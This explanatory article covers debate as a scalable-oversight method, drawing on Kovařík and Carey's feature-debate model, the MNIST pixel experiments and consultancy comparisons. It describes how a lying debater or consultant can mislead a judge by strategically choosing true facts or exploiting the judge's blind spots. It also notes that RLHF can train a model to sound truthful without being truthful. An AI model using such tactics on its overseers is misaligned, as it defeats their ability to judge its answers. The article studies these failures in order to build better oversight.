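# How debate narrows what a judge thinks possible, and when the judge's uncertainty keeps debate from the truth

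## What is a debate before a judge, and what does an argument rule out?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work a person cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the system that convinces the judge earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of several techniques, called scalable oversight, for using a weaker overseer to supervise a stronger system.

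A debate can be modeled as a process of elimination. The judge begins with many possible states of affairs, each true argument rules some of them out, and the judge's opinion follows from what remains. But the judge can rule out most of the possibilities without getting closer to the right answer, and true arguments can even move the judge's opinion away from it.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

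Developers often train AI systems on human approval. For example, nobody can write a formula for a good backflip, but people can watch a simulated robot attempt one and pick the better tries, and a training algorithm can turn those choices into a reward. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on people recognizing good results. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use Go as an example where people would fail to recognize them. Some moves by the Go program AlphaGo looked strange or plainly wrong to human experts, so its developers could not have trained it by rewarding the moves that experts liked.

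Bad work that looks fine is a worse problem than good work that looks odd. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. A rater could ask a second AI system to look for flaws, but its criticism may also have flaws that the rater cannot see, and so may the reply to that criticism. Irving and colleagues suggested having two equally capable systems continue this exchange as a game until it reaches something a person can judge.

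### The game and its central claim

The simplest version of the game goes like this:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. Nothing stops them from giving the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

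The game is mainly used for training. After training, the developers can stop after step 2 and take the answer, on the theory that a system that has learned to expect a challenge will not give an answer it cannot defend.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge would have chosen Bali after Bob's first statement and Alaska after Alice's second, so the debate should run until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, however sure the judge feels before then. The exchange follows only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to fight over, and leaves out nearly everything else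 one could say about either place.

All of this rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They offer it as a hypothesis, and say that whether it is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it holds, they hope that the game rewards honesty at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own.

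Their best illustration of why it might hold is a photograph of a cat, which the debaters can see and the judge cannot. The honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, who is arguing for a dog, has to explain the green and says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that a blade of grass would show green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around that spot. Each lie commits the liar to further claims about the surroundings, until the honest debater can reveal a pixel that contradicts one of them. Irving and colleagues found lying "extremely difficult" when they played this game among themselves, though only informally.

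The argument is weaker where the judge cannot follow how the two sides' arguments conflict. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that a liar can win simply by being more convincing, especially when both the truth and the lie are too hard for the judge to reason through. Irving and colleagues similarly worried that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Michael and colleagues therefore claim only that debate favours honesty as long as the winning strategies inform the judge rather than trick, confuse or outlast the judge.

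Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded the positions of four language models on 145 moral and other contested questions, then had the models debate them. The models won more often when defending the position they already held, although a separate AI evaluator rated their arguments against that position as better made. This modestly supports the central claim. Because the questions had no agreed right answers, the experiment shows that the models won less often when arguing insincerely, but leaves open whether arguing for something false has the same effect. Much may also depend on the judge, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates.

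### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a version of debate without an opponent, to test whether the opponent matters. A single expert argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides. The experimenters assign the expert the correct answer half the time and a wrong answer otherwise, and the judge does not know which. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person faces one capable system that may be arguing for something false.

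A person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in this setup, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes. The forced coin toss is artificial, though, since a real model might be right far more than half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede that the coin toss probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, and they also ran "open" consultancy, where the expert picks which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise drops the forced advocacy of wrong answers. If debate beats only the coin-toss version, that is fairly weak evidence in its favor.

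### Worlds, and what the judge learns about them

Kovařík and Carey defined terms for analyzing when debate works. A *world* is one complete way things might be, and *W* is the set of all worlds. The *prior* π gives each world a probability before the debate starts. The debaters know which world is true, but the judge does not. A *question* is a function *f* that gives each world an answer between 0 and 1. For a yes/no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

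An *experiment* is anything the judge can do to narrow down the possible worlds. Formally, it assigns each world *w* a set of worlds *e(w)*. If *w* is the true world, a judge who runs the experiment learns that the true world is in *e(w)*. For example, if the worlds are pictures, looking at a single pixel rules out every picture with a different colour in that place.

A debater's statement can do the same if the judge can rely on it. Kovařík and Carey mostly assume that the judge can. A competent debater would not make a false report, they reason, because the opponent would point it out and the judge could test it and punish the liar. Irving and colleagues make a similar demand when they remark that debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. The judge could not have relied on Alice's remark about the passport, because Bob's reply partly undid it. A safe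 version would have been "A passport ordered the ordinary way will arrive too late."

The *feasible set* contains the worlds that are consistent with everything the judge has learned. If the judge has learned that the true world lies in *E*₁, then in *E*₂, and so on up to *E*ₖ, the feasible set is the intersection

*F* = *E*₁ ∩ *E*₂ ∩ … ∩ *E*ₖ.

Because this is an intersection, a new argument can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. The order of the arguments doesn't affect the final set. If every argument is true, the true world stays in the set.

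The judge's probabilities after the evidence are the *posterior*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the update as two operations: set the probability of every excluded world to zero, then multiply the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. For a world *v* in the feasible set,

π(*v* | *F*) = π(*v*) / π(*F*),

where π(*F*) is the total prior probability of the feasible worlds. If one surviving world was twice as probable as another before the argument, it is still twice as probable afterwards. The judge's belief about the question is then the average of *f* over the surviving worlds, weighted by the posterior.

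### Three ballots

Suppose a committee of three members, A, B and C, voted on a grant that needed two yes votes for approval. The debaters have seen the ballots. The judge must decide whether the committee approved the grant.

There are eight possible worlds, one for each way the three could have voted. In the true world, YNN, A voted yes and B and C voted no, so the correct answer is no. The judge starts out thinking all eight worlds are equally likely. The debater arguing for "yes" reveals A's ballot, and the debater arguing for "no" replies with B's. The last row of the table adds C's ballot for comparison.

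| Ballots revealed | Surviving worlds | Belief in "yes" | Uncertainty about the answer | Distance of belief from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | YYY, YYN, YNY, YNN, NYY, NYN, NNY, NNN | 4/8 = 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| A: yes | YYY, YYN, YNY, YNN | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.81 bits | 0.75 |
| A: yes, B: no | YNY, YNN | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| A: yes, B: no, C: no | YNN | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |

The fourth column uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If the judge gives "yes" probability *p*, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the judge is certain.

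The number of possible worlds halves at each step, from eight to four to two to one. The judge's uncertainty about the answer drops after A's ballot but returns to its starting level after B's, so with three quarters of the worlds ruled out, the judge knows no more about the grant than at the start. Both ballots are true, but A's moves the judge further from the right answer even as it makes the judge more confident, and B's moves the judge back toward it.

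If the judge instead wanted to know only how A voted, the first ballot would settle the question, even though four worlds would still be possible. Counting the remaining worlds is therefore informative only if we also know the function that maps each world to an answer.

On average, evidence cannot increase uncertainty, but a single piece of evidence can. After A's ballot, the judge's uncertainty is 0.81 bits. It falls to zero if B voted yes and rises to 1 bit if B voted no. The two cases are equally likely, so the judge's expected uncertainty after seeing B's ballot is half a bit. This reasoning assumes that B's ballot was revealed regardless of what was on it. A debater who is trying to win picks ballots for what is on them, but the judge in Kovařík and Carey's model ignores that and updates on each fact as if nobody had selected it.

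The judge's conclusion also depends on the prior. Suppose the judge had initially believed that each member votes yes with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The same two ballots still leave YNY and YNN, but their prior probabilities are now 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. Ruling out the other worlds preserves this four-to-one ratio, so the judge ends up 80% confident that the committee approved the grant, even though the true world is YNN, in which the committee turned it down.

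### When a debate counts as promoting truth

*Debate error* is the distance between the answer that wins the debate and the true answer. For a winning answer *a* in world *w*, it is |*f(w)* − *a*|. It can differ from the error in the judge's belief. Suppose the true answer is "no" (0), and the judge awards the win to whichever answer is nearer to their final belief. If the judge ends at 0.8, "yes" (1) wins, so the debate error is 1 while the belief is off by 0.8. If the judge ends at 0.5, the answers tie. Kovařík and Carey break ties at random, so the wrong answer wins half the time.

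They assess a debate by its outcome when both sides play optimally. A debate is *truth-promoting* if its error is zero under every optimal way of playing, in every world with nonzero prior probability. It is ε-truth-promoting if the error under those conditions never exceeds ε. They also define a looser version that averages the error over worlds drawn from the prior, and a debate can do well by that standard while failing completely in a few rare worlds.

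With one statement each, the debate about the grant is not truth-promoting. In world YNN, the judge who began with equal probabilities ends at even odds, so a debater loses nothing by answering "yes". With two statements each, the debate becomes truth-promoting, because whoever answers "no" in YNN can show the ballots of both B and C, which settles the question whatever the judge thought beforehand. If both debaters had planned to answer "yes", either could do better by switching to "no". The same holds in the other seven worlds, because the correct side always has at least two ballots to show.

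The definition assumes optimal play, which real training may not produce. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI post that announced the proposal, Amodei and Irving acknowledged that self-play had worked well for Go and other games but that they had no theoretical guarantee it would work for debate.

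## How do debaters choose which facts to reveal?

The debate over the grant was a small example of *feature debate*, Kovařík and Carey's model of debate in which debaters can only reveal facts. They took the idea from a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could not see the rest. The model is simple enough to solve exactly, and the solution shows when a debater does best by giving the true answer.

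### The rules of feature debate

In this model, a world is an endless list of *features*, *w* = (*w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, …), each a number between 0 and 1. A ballot is a feature that takes only the values 0 (no) and 1 (yes). The function *f* turns the list into the answer, and it may depend on only a few of the features. The debate goes like this:

1. Both debaters see the world and the question. Each names an answer between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. Call the answers *a*₁ and *a*₂.
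2. A coin toss decides who argues first.
3. The debaters take turns until each has made *N* arguments. An argument reveals the true value of one feature that nobody has revealed yet.
4. The judge reports their final belief about the question, the *posterior mean* f̂. For a yes/no question, this is the probability of "yes".
5. The debater whose answer is nearer to f̂ wins, by the margin

*u*₁ = |f̂ − *a*₂| − |f̂ − *a*₁|, with *u*₂ = −*u*₁.

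If the debaters answer 0.9 and 0.4 and the judge's final estimate is 0.75, the first debater is off by 0.15 and the second by 0.35, so the first gains 0.2 and the second loses 0.2. The true answer affects these payoffs only through the facts the debaters can reveal.

Because the list of facts is endless, a debater who has run out of helpful ones can always pass by revealing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the committee's front door.

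Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their model because they expect the opponent to expose them. The judge can check only one feature per debate, but one is enough if the opponent, who knows the true value of every feature, tells the judge which to check. Irving and colleagues' cat-and-dog game has a similar limit, since each player may reveal only one pixel. Players can describe as many pixels as they like in words, and an opponent who doesn't use their one pixel to disprove a description in effect admits that it is true. This argument works only if the opponent recognizes the lie and the judge can trust the check, so it applies much better to claims about a pixel's colour than to claims about someone's motives.

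The model also leaves out claims like "this brown patch is the dog's ear", which summarize many features at once. Kovařík and Carey regard this as a serious omission. Such claims save time, and they commit the speaker to further claims that the opponent can attack. In feature debate, debaters only state the values of features, so nobody can catch them in a contradiction. The model therefore tests only whether choosing true facts strategically informs or misleads the judge.

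### The advantage of speaking second

Once both debaters have named their answers, they compete over a single number, f̂. Raising f̂ never hurts the debater with the higher answer, and lowering it never hurts the other debater. Both know every feature and can predict how the judge will react, so they can work out their best moves by reasoning backwards from the last argument.

Where the tug-of-war ends may depend on who starts it. Kovařík and Carey define one value for each order of speaking. Here *i*₁ is the feature revealed first, *i*₂ the feature revealed second, and so on up to *i*₂ₙ, where the *n* in the subscript stands for the *N* arguments that each side makes:

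*L* = max over *i*₁, min over *i*₂, …, max over *i*₂ₙ₋₁, min over *i*₂ₙ of f̂

*H* = min over *i*₁, max over *i*₂, …, min over *i*₂ₙ₋₁, max over *i*₂ₙ of f̂

*L* is the judge's final belief when the debater pushing it up speaks first and the debater pushing it down speaks last. *H* is the final belief when they speak in the opposite order. *L* is never greater than *H*, because a debater does at least as well replying to a known move as moving first.

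To illustrate the gap, suppose the question is whether any sober witness reported seeing a van. There are two witnesses, each of whom may have reported the van and may have been drunk. The judge treats these four features as independent and gives each a probability of one half, so the judge's initial probability of "yes" is 7/16, or about 0.44. In fact, both witnesses reported the van and both were drunk, so the correct answer is "no", or 0. Each debater gets one argument.

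| Who speaks first | First argument | Belief | Reply | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The debater pushing up | Witness 1 reported the van | 0.625 | Witness 1 was drunk | *L* = 0.25 |
| The debater pushing down | Witness 1 was drunk | 0.25 | Witness 2 reported the van | *H* = 0.5 |

Neither debater could improve on their move in either row. Replying is an advantage because the debater can choose a witness after seeing the opponent's move. A debater pushing down can discredit the witness the opponent has just used, and a debater pushing up can turn to the witness nobody has discredited.

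### Which answers the debaters give

Kovařík and Carey prove in Lemma 8, their main tool, that the optimal answers are exactly those from *L* to *H*, inclusive. The proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose the debaters give different answers and then argue as well as possible. The final belief will be either *L* or *H*, depending on whether the debater with the higher answer speaks first or second. The coin toss makes the two equally likely. The first debater's expected payoff is therefore

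E[*u*₁] = ½(|*L* − *a*₂| + |*H* − *a*₂|) − ½(|*L* − *a*₁| + |*H* − *a*₁|).

Now take any answer *a* and add its distance from *L* to its distance from *H*. If *a* lies between them, the sum is always *H* − *L*, wherever in the interval *a* is. If *a* lies outside, the sum is *H* − *L* plus twice the distance from *a* to the nearer end. Writing *d*(*a*) for that distance, and setting it to zero inside the interval, we get

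E[*u*₁] = *d*(*a*₂) − *d*(*a*₁).

Whatever the opponent answers, a debater loses by stepping outside the interval, and all the answers inside it are equally good. (In their appendix, Kovařík and Carey give half this amount, apparently because of a slip in an intermediate formula. The optimal answers are the same either way.)

The bound on the error follows directly. Since any answer between *L* and *H* might win, the worst debate error in world *w* is the distance from the truth to the farther end:

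max(|*L* − *f*(*w*)|, |*H* − *f*(*w*)|).

In the example of the van, the truth is 0 and the optimal answers run from 0.25 to 0.5, so the debate error may be as large as 0.5. The debaters also have a reason to avoid the true answer, because a debater who gives it loses 0.25 on average against an opponent who answers anywhere in that interval. If each debater gets one more argument, the one arguing for "no" can show that both witnesses were drunk. This brings the judge's belief to 0 in either order, so 0 becomes the only optimal answer.

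A large distance between *L* and *H* can also be a warning. If both debaters answer inside the interval, the one who speaks second wins by |*a*₁ − *a*₂|, which can be as much as *H* − *L*. The truth can't be close to both ends of a wide interval, so the worst error is at least half its width. Kovařík and Carey draw the practical rule that if reversing the order of speaking changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. The coin toss makes the game fair to the debaters but doesn't reduce this error.

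Carro and colleagues found that when language models debated in turns, the second debater had the advantage. Their questions had no agreed right answers, so we can't tell whether the advantage was larger in debates that ended in the wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey say that real debates might instead favour the first speaker, who gets to frame the issue.

The rule can't certify that a debate is sound, because *L* and *H* can coincide at a wrong answer, as the committee's vote will show.

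### How many arguments are enough?

Proposition 9 in Kovařík and Carey's paper states that debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most *N* features and each debater has *N* arguments. Either debater can then reveal every relevant feature alone, which makes the judge's belief equal the true answer. The debater pushing up can therefore keep the belief from ending below the truth, and the debater pushing down can keep it from ending above. So *L* and *H* both equal the truth, and by Lemma 8 the true answer is the only optimal one.

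The guarantee holds whatever the judge's prior, provided it gives the true world some probability. It also doesn't require an honest debater. Even if both debaters care only about winning, each gives the true answer because the other could expose a false one.

The debate may need fewer than *N* arguments from each debater. Suppose the three-member committee has the same uniform prior as before, but A and B voted yes and C voted no. The world is then (1,1,0) in the model's notation, and the correct answer is 1 because the majority approved the grant.

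With one argument each, one side shows a yes vote and the other shows a no vote, and the judge ends at even odds, as in the first debate over the grant. The order of speaking doesn't change this, so *L* and *H* are both 1/2. The debate still fails, because the only optimal answer is 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2.

With two arguments each, the majority side can again show two matching ballots, whatever the votes were. Here the judge's belief ends at 1 in either order, and 1 is the only optimal answer.

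The answer here depends on three features, so Proposition 9's condition is three arguments each. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, since two arguments each were enough. The gap between the two numbers grows with the size of the committee. With 101 members, the condition is 101 arguments each, but 51 are enough because the side with the majority can always show 51 votes. Fifty each would be too few, because after a vote of 51 to 50, each side could show 50 votes and the judge would be back at even odds.

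A debate thus never needs more arguments than there are features that affect the answer, and it may need fewer. In these examples, it needs only as many as the correct side needs to settle the question. Some questions require the full number, and for those Kovařík and Carey show that being even one argument short can make the error as large as possible.

### The pixel experiment

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested something close to feature debate using MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The pixels were the features, and the question was which digit the image showed. The whole image represented knowledge that an AI system has and its overseer lacks.

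Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to name the digit in an image from six nonzero pixels chosen at random. They trained another judge on four pixels. On new images with randomly chosen pixels, the six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%. They stopped training both judges before the debates, because debate is meant for questions where nobody has the correct answers a judge would need to keep learning.

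In each debate, one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing nonzero pixels, three each in the longer game and two each in the shorter. The judge then compared its scores for the two claimed digits and ignored the other eight. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, where a 5 looks like a 6. The honest debater responds with pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank.

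The debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs also use. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations, checked the judge's verdict at the end of each, and spent more of its trials on moves that had worked well. It then played the move it had tried most often. Because the search could check the judge's verdicts freely, the experiment approximates the best possible play against this judge. It gives little evidence of how well debaters could learn to play from experience.

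Irving and colleagues ran the game under two rules for the liar. Under the stricter rule, the liar had to commit to one false digit before the first pixel was revealed. Under the looser rule, the liar won if the judge ended up favouring any wrong digit. The table gives the share of debates that the honest debater won.

| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater moves | Liar need not commit | Liar commits in advance |
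|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | First | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Second | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | First | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Second | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The headline result, a rise from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four, compares two different measures. The lower figures are the judge's accuracy at picking one digit out of ten from random pixels, where blind guessing would score 10%. The higher figures are how often the honest debater won a comparison between two digits.

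The comparison is less lopsided than it sounds, because the honest debater had to beat every possible lie. Irving and colleagues played a separate game against each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a loss if any of the nine lies succeeded. Because the search is partly random, taking the liar's best result out of nine would reward luck, so they averaged three games for each lie. Without this correction, the honest debater wins 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four. For any fixed set of pixels, the true digit beats all nine lies exactly when it is the judge's first choice out of ten. The honest debater's advantage under the stricter rule is that it can show different pixels against different lies.

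The looser rule allows a more direct comparison with the baseline, because the judge picks from all ten digits in both. Under this rule, debate adds 15 percentage points with six pixels, about half of the headline gain, and 11.5 with four, less than a third of it. The rest of the gain appears only when the liar has to commit to a claim. Irving and colleagues take this as support for having debaters state their claims at the start, because a fixed claim leaves the honest side fewer arguments to prepare for.

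Six pixels are generally far too few to determine a digit, so Proposition 9 gives no guarantee here, but the honest side still won most of the time. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image usually contains more pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie. This might not be true of other subjects.

Most of the liars' wins came from claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. The best evidence against an 8 is an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, but the honest debater could not reveal it.

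The order of speaking also mattered. With six pixels, moving second helped the honest debater by 14 points when the liar could adapt, but by only 3 points when the liar had to commit. The order effect was smallest where the debate was most accurate, as Kovařík and Carey's rule would suggest. Imperfect search may explain part of the effect, though. In a later replication, the second player had a very large advantage when both debaters searched only briefly, and most of it disappeared when they searched for longer. The researchers suspected that the second player benefits from having fewer moves to look ahead. They ran their strongest debaters on only 100 images, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

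The same researchers then used debate for its intended purpose, to provide a training signal. A neural network guessed the digit in a full image, a debate tested the guess against a liar, and the network learned from the guess only if the guess won. The network never received the correct labels, but it became more accurate than the debates that trained it, probably because some of the debates' mistakes cancelled out.

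### Is it the opponent that helps?

The 2018 experiment compared pixels chosen by debaters with pixels chosen at random. A tougher comparison is consultancy, in which a single well-informed system picks all the evidence. The LessWrong post *my personal research agenda version 1* describes such a test, again on MNIST, in which the judge sees only four of an image's 36 cells. In consultancy, one agent picks the digit and the four cells that make the judge most confident. The agent chooses its own answer, as in the "open" consultancy of Kenton and colleagues. In debate, the agent commits to a digit and then shares the choice of the four cells with an opponent, who tries to lower the judge's confidence in that digit.

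The measure of success also differs from the one in 2018. It is how often the agent commits to the right digit, whatever the judge concludes afterwards. This suits a method meant only for training. By this measure, debate recovered about 95% of the accuracy of a classifier that sees the whole image, and consultancy recovered about 90%.

A fuller follow-up study used the same grid on pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects. The researchers tested each collection in its original form and in a processed form that removes the simplest cues, making six sets. When the judge was trained on random cells and then left unchanged, debate beat consultancy on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points.

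In one experiment, the agents chose at random from their best few options instead of always taking the best one, which made them weaker. The judge became more accurate in consultancy as the consultant got weaker. A strong consultant searches all 58,905 possible sets of four cells and finds unusual ones that make the judge confident in a wrong answer. A weak consultant rarely finds these sets. In a debate, the opponent controls half of the cells, which prevents most of these misleading selections, so the judge's accuracy stayed about the same however strong the debaters were.

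The researchers found they could get nearly all of this benefit without an opponent. They averaged the judge's verdicts over every possible choice of four cells and took the digit with the highest average. This method was right 93.5% of the time on the original digits, compared with 95.3% for debate and 90.4% for consultancy. On the processed digits it did better than debate, at 94.7% against about 93%. In this setting, then, the opponent mainly prevented the agent from exploiting the judge's blind spots. Debate might add more on questions where random evidence is useless. For example, four random lines of a book are unlikely to answer a particular question about the plot.

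The outcome changed again when the researchers trained the judge on the kind of evidence it would face. They also showed it which digit the agent had claimed, and kept training it on correct labels while the agents adapted to it. The table shows how often the agent committed to the right digit on the original MNIST images, against an opponent that attacks but never proposes a digit.

| Who picks the four cells | Judge trained on random cells, then unchanged | Judge trained on the cells that agents pick |
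|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| Two debaters, two cells at a time | 95.3% | 93.4% |
| Two debaters, one cell at a time | 95.3% | 88.9% |

Debate loses its lead when the judge is trained. The trained judge mostly learned to accept the agent's claim, but it penalized false claims often enough that the agent usually did best by naming the true digit. A consultant facing this judge therefore has little to gain by making a false claim. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the agents facing the trained judge searched only a sample of the possible moves. Comparisons within the second column are fairer, and they show no benefit from adding an opponent. Training a judge this way also requires correct labels, which developers would not have for the questions that debate is supposed to answer.

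The follow-up also exposed a problem in the payoffs of feature debate. If both debaters give the same answer, *a*₁ = *a*₂, then *u*₁ is zero whatever the judge believes, so neither debater has a reason to prefer revealing one fact over another. In one version of the image game, the opponent also had to name a digit at the start, and the two agents often named the same one. With two cells at a time and a judge that could not see the claims, the first agent was right 93.8% of the time, but the judge, using the cells the agents revealed, was right only 58.4% of the time, slightly worse than with random cells. When the researchers let the opponent wait until all four cells were visible before naming a digit, the judge's accuracy rose to 87.8%.

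## How quickly do the possible worlds shrink when each argument halves one range?

In feature debate, a single argument tells the judge the exact value of a feature. Real arguments often give only partial information, such as the city someone lives in but not their address. Kovařík and Carey model this with *information-limited debate*, in which each argument halves the possible range of one feature. For some questions, such arguments limit the debate's possible error long before the judge knows all the facts.

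### One digit per argument

Any number between 0 and 1 has a binary form, a string of 0s and 1s after the point. The first digit is 0 if the number is in the lower half of the range and 1 if it is in the upper half. The second digit does the same for the half that contains the number, and so on. The number 0.75 is 0.11 in binary because it lies in the upper half of the range and in the upper half of what remains.

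Only the arguments differ from those in feature debate:

- Each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature.
- The digits of a feature must come out in order, so nobody can reveal the second before the first.
- Every revealed digit is true, as before.

Kovařík and Carey illustrate the game with a world that has two features, *w* = (0.6, 0.25), which they draw as a point in a square. In binary, 0.6 begins 0.1001 and 0.25 is 0.01. The first argument reveals that the first feature has a 1 right after the point, which removes the left half of the square. The second reveals that its next digit is 0, so the first feature lies in [0.5, 0.75]. The third reveals that the second feature has a 0 right after the point, which removes the top half of the remaining strip. The rectangle that remains is a quarter as wide and half as tall as the square, so it has 1/8 of the area, and it still contains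 the true point.

Debaters must reveal digits in order, which keeps the remaining values in a single interval. Suppose a debater could reveal the second binary digit of 0.6 without the first. The judge would learn that the feature lies in either [0, 0.25] or [0.5, 0.75]. That would rule out half the possible values, but the lowest and highest would still be 0.75 apart.

### A smaller range can make the belief worse

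Suppose the judge thinks all points in the square are equally likely, and the question is whether the first feature exceeds 0.55. The feature's value is 0.6, so the correct answer is yes. The table shows how the judge's belief changes as the digits of that feature are revealed. The last two columns show what happens if the question is instead "What is the value of the first feature?"

| Digits revealed | Surviving range | Belief in "yes" | Uncertainty about yes or no | Estimate of the value | Error of the estimate |
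|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.99 bits | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0.625 | 0.025 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0.5625 | 0.0375 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.594 | 0.006 |

The first digit raises the belief in the right answer from 0.45 to 0.9, but the next two lower it to 0.6. Those two digits rule out only values above 0.55, where the answer is yes. After three digits, seven eighths of the range is gone but the judge is almost as uncertain as at the start, and the fourth digit settles the question.

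A debater arguing for "yes" would like to go straight to the fourth digit, but the rules require someone to reveal the second and third first, and both of those help the other side. Working backwards from the last move, as in feature debate, gives these optimal answers:

| Arguments each | Optimal answers | Largest debate error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
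| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The largest possible error doubles when each debater gets three arguments instead of two. With three, a "no" debater who speaks last has enough turns to end the debate on the third digit, leaving the other side no turn to reveal the fourth. With four arguments each, the "yes" debater can reveal all the necessary digits alone.

The error in the estimate of the feature's value also rises twice, but it can never exceed half the width of the remaining range, and each digit halves that width.

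### Volume and diameter

The area of the rectangle measures how many worlds remain. With infinitely many features, the corresponding measure is the prior probability of the feasible set, or its *volume* if all worlds are equally likely. But to limit the judge's error, we need to know how different the remaining worlds are.

Kovařík and Carey measure the difference between two worlds *v* and *w* with a weighted distance:

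ρ(*v*, *w*) = |*v*₁ − *w*₁|/2 + |*v*₂ − *w*₂|/4 + |*v*₃ − *w*₃|/8 + …

The first feature adds at most 1/2 to the distance between two worlds, the second at most 1/4, and so on. The *diameter* of a set is the greatest distance between any two worlds in it. The weights add up to 1, so the set of all worlds has diameter 1.

Sets with the same volume can have very different diameters. In the two-feature example, the square has a diameter of 3/4, and any three digits reduce its area to 1/8. If two of them describe the first feature and one the second, as in Kovařík and Carey's picture, the diameter falls to 0.25. If all three describe the first feature, it falls to 0.31. If all three describe the second, it falls only to 0.53. Even a million digits about the first feature would leave a diameter of at least 0.25, because the judge would know nothing about the second.

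The same distinction matters in *active learning*, where a program chooses which examples it wants people to label. *Diameter-Based Active Learning* (Tosh and Dasgupta, 2017) considers the set of classifiers that agree with all the labels so far, which plays the same role as the judge's feasible set. The distance between two classifiers is the share of examples on which they disagree, and the set's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its members. If any surviving classifier might be the right one, the worst-case error of picking one is the diameter. Many active-learning methods instead try to reduce the set's prior probability, which Tosh and Dasgupta argue is not the best strategy for making few mistakes.

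*Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Chiotellis and colleagues, 2020) supports this with tests on four image datasets, including MNIST, in which methods that reduced the diameter performed better than methods that reduced the prior probability. This is evidence about learning rather than debate, where an opponent chooses half of the evidence.

Queries cannot always reduce the diameter at a steady rate, so Tosh and Dasgupta use the average distance between two classifiers drawn at random from the set. However, a small average guarantees a good choice only if the right classifier has a large enough share of the probability. Suppose 99% of the probability is on a tight cluster of wrong classifiers and 1% is on the right one, far away. The average distance is then small, but a random choice is almost always badly wrong. A judge with a poor prior can be in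 the same position, which is a reason to use the full diameter when we want a guarantee.

### From diameter to debate error

A small diameter is useful only if similar worlds have similar answers. A question is *Lipschitz continuous* if there is a constant *C* such that, for any two worlds,

|*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)| ≤ *C* · ρ(*v*, *w*).

*C* limits how fast the answer can change from one world to another. Suppose the question is how expensive a building project will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Labour accounts for half of the scale, materials for a quarter, permits for an eighth, and so on. Then *f*(*w*) = *w*₁/2 + *w*₂/4 + *w*₃/8 + …, and *C* is 1. The question about the threshold of 0.55 has no such constant, because the answer can jump from 0 to 1 between two worlds however close they are.

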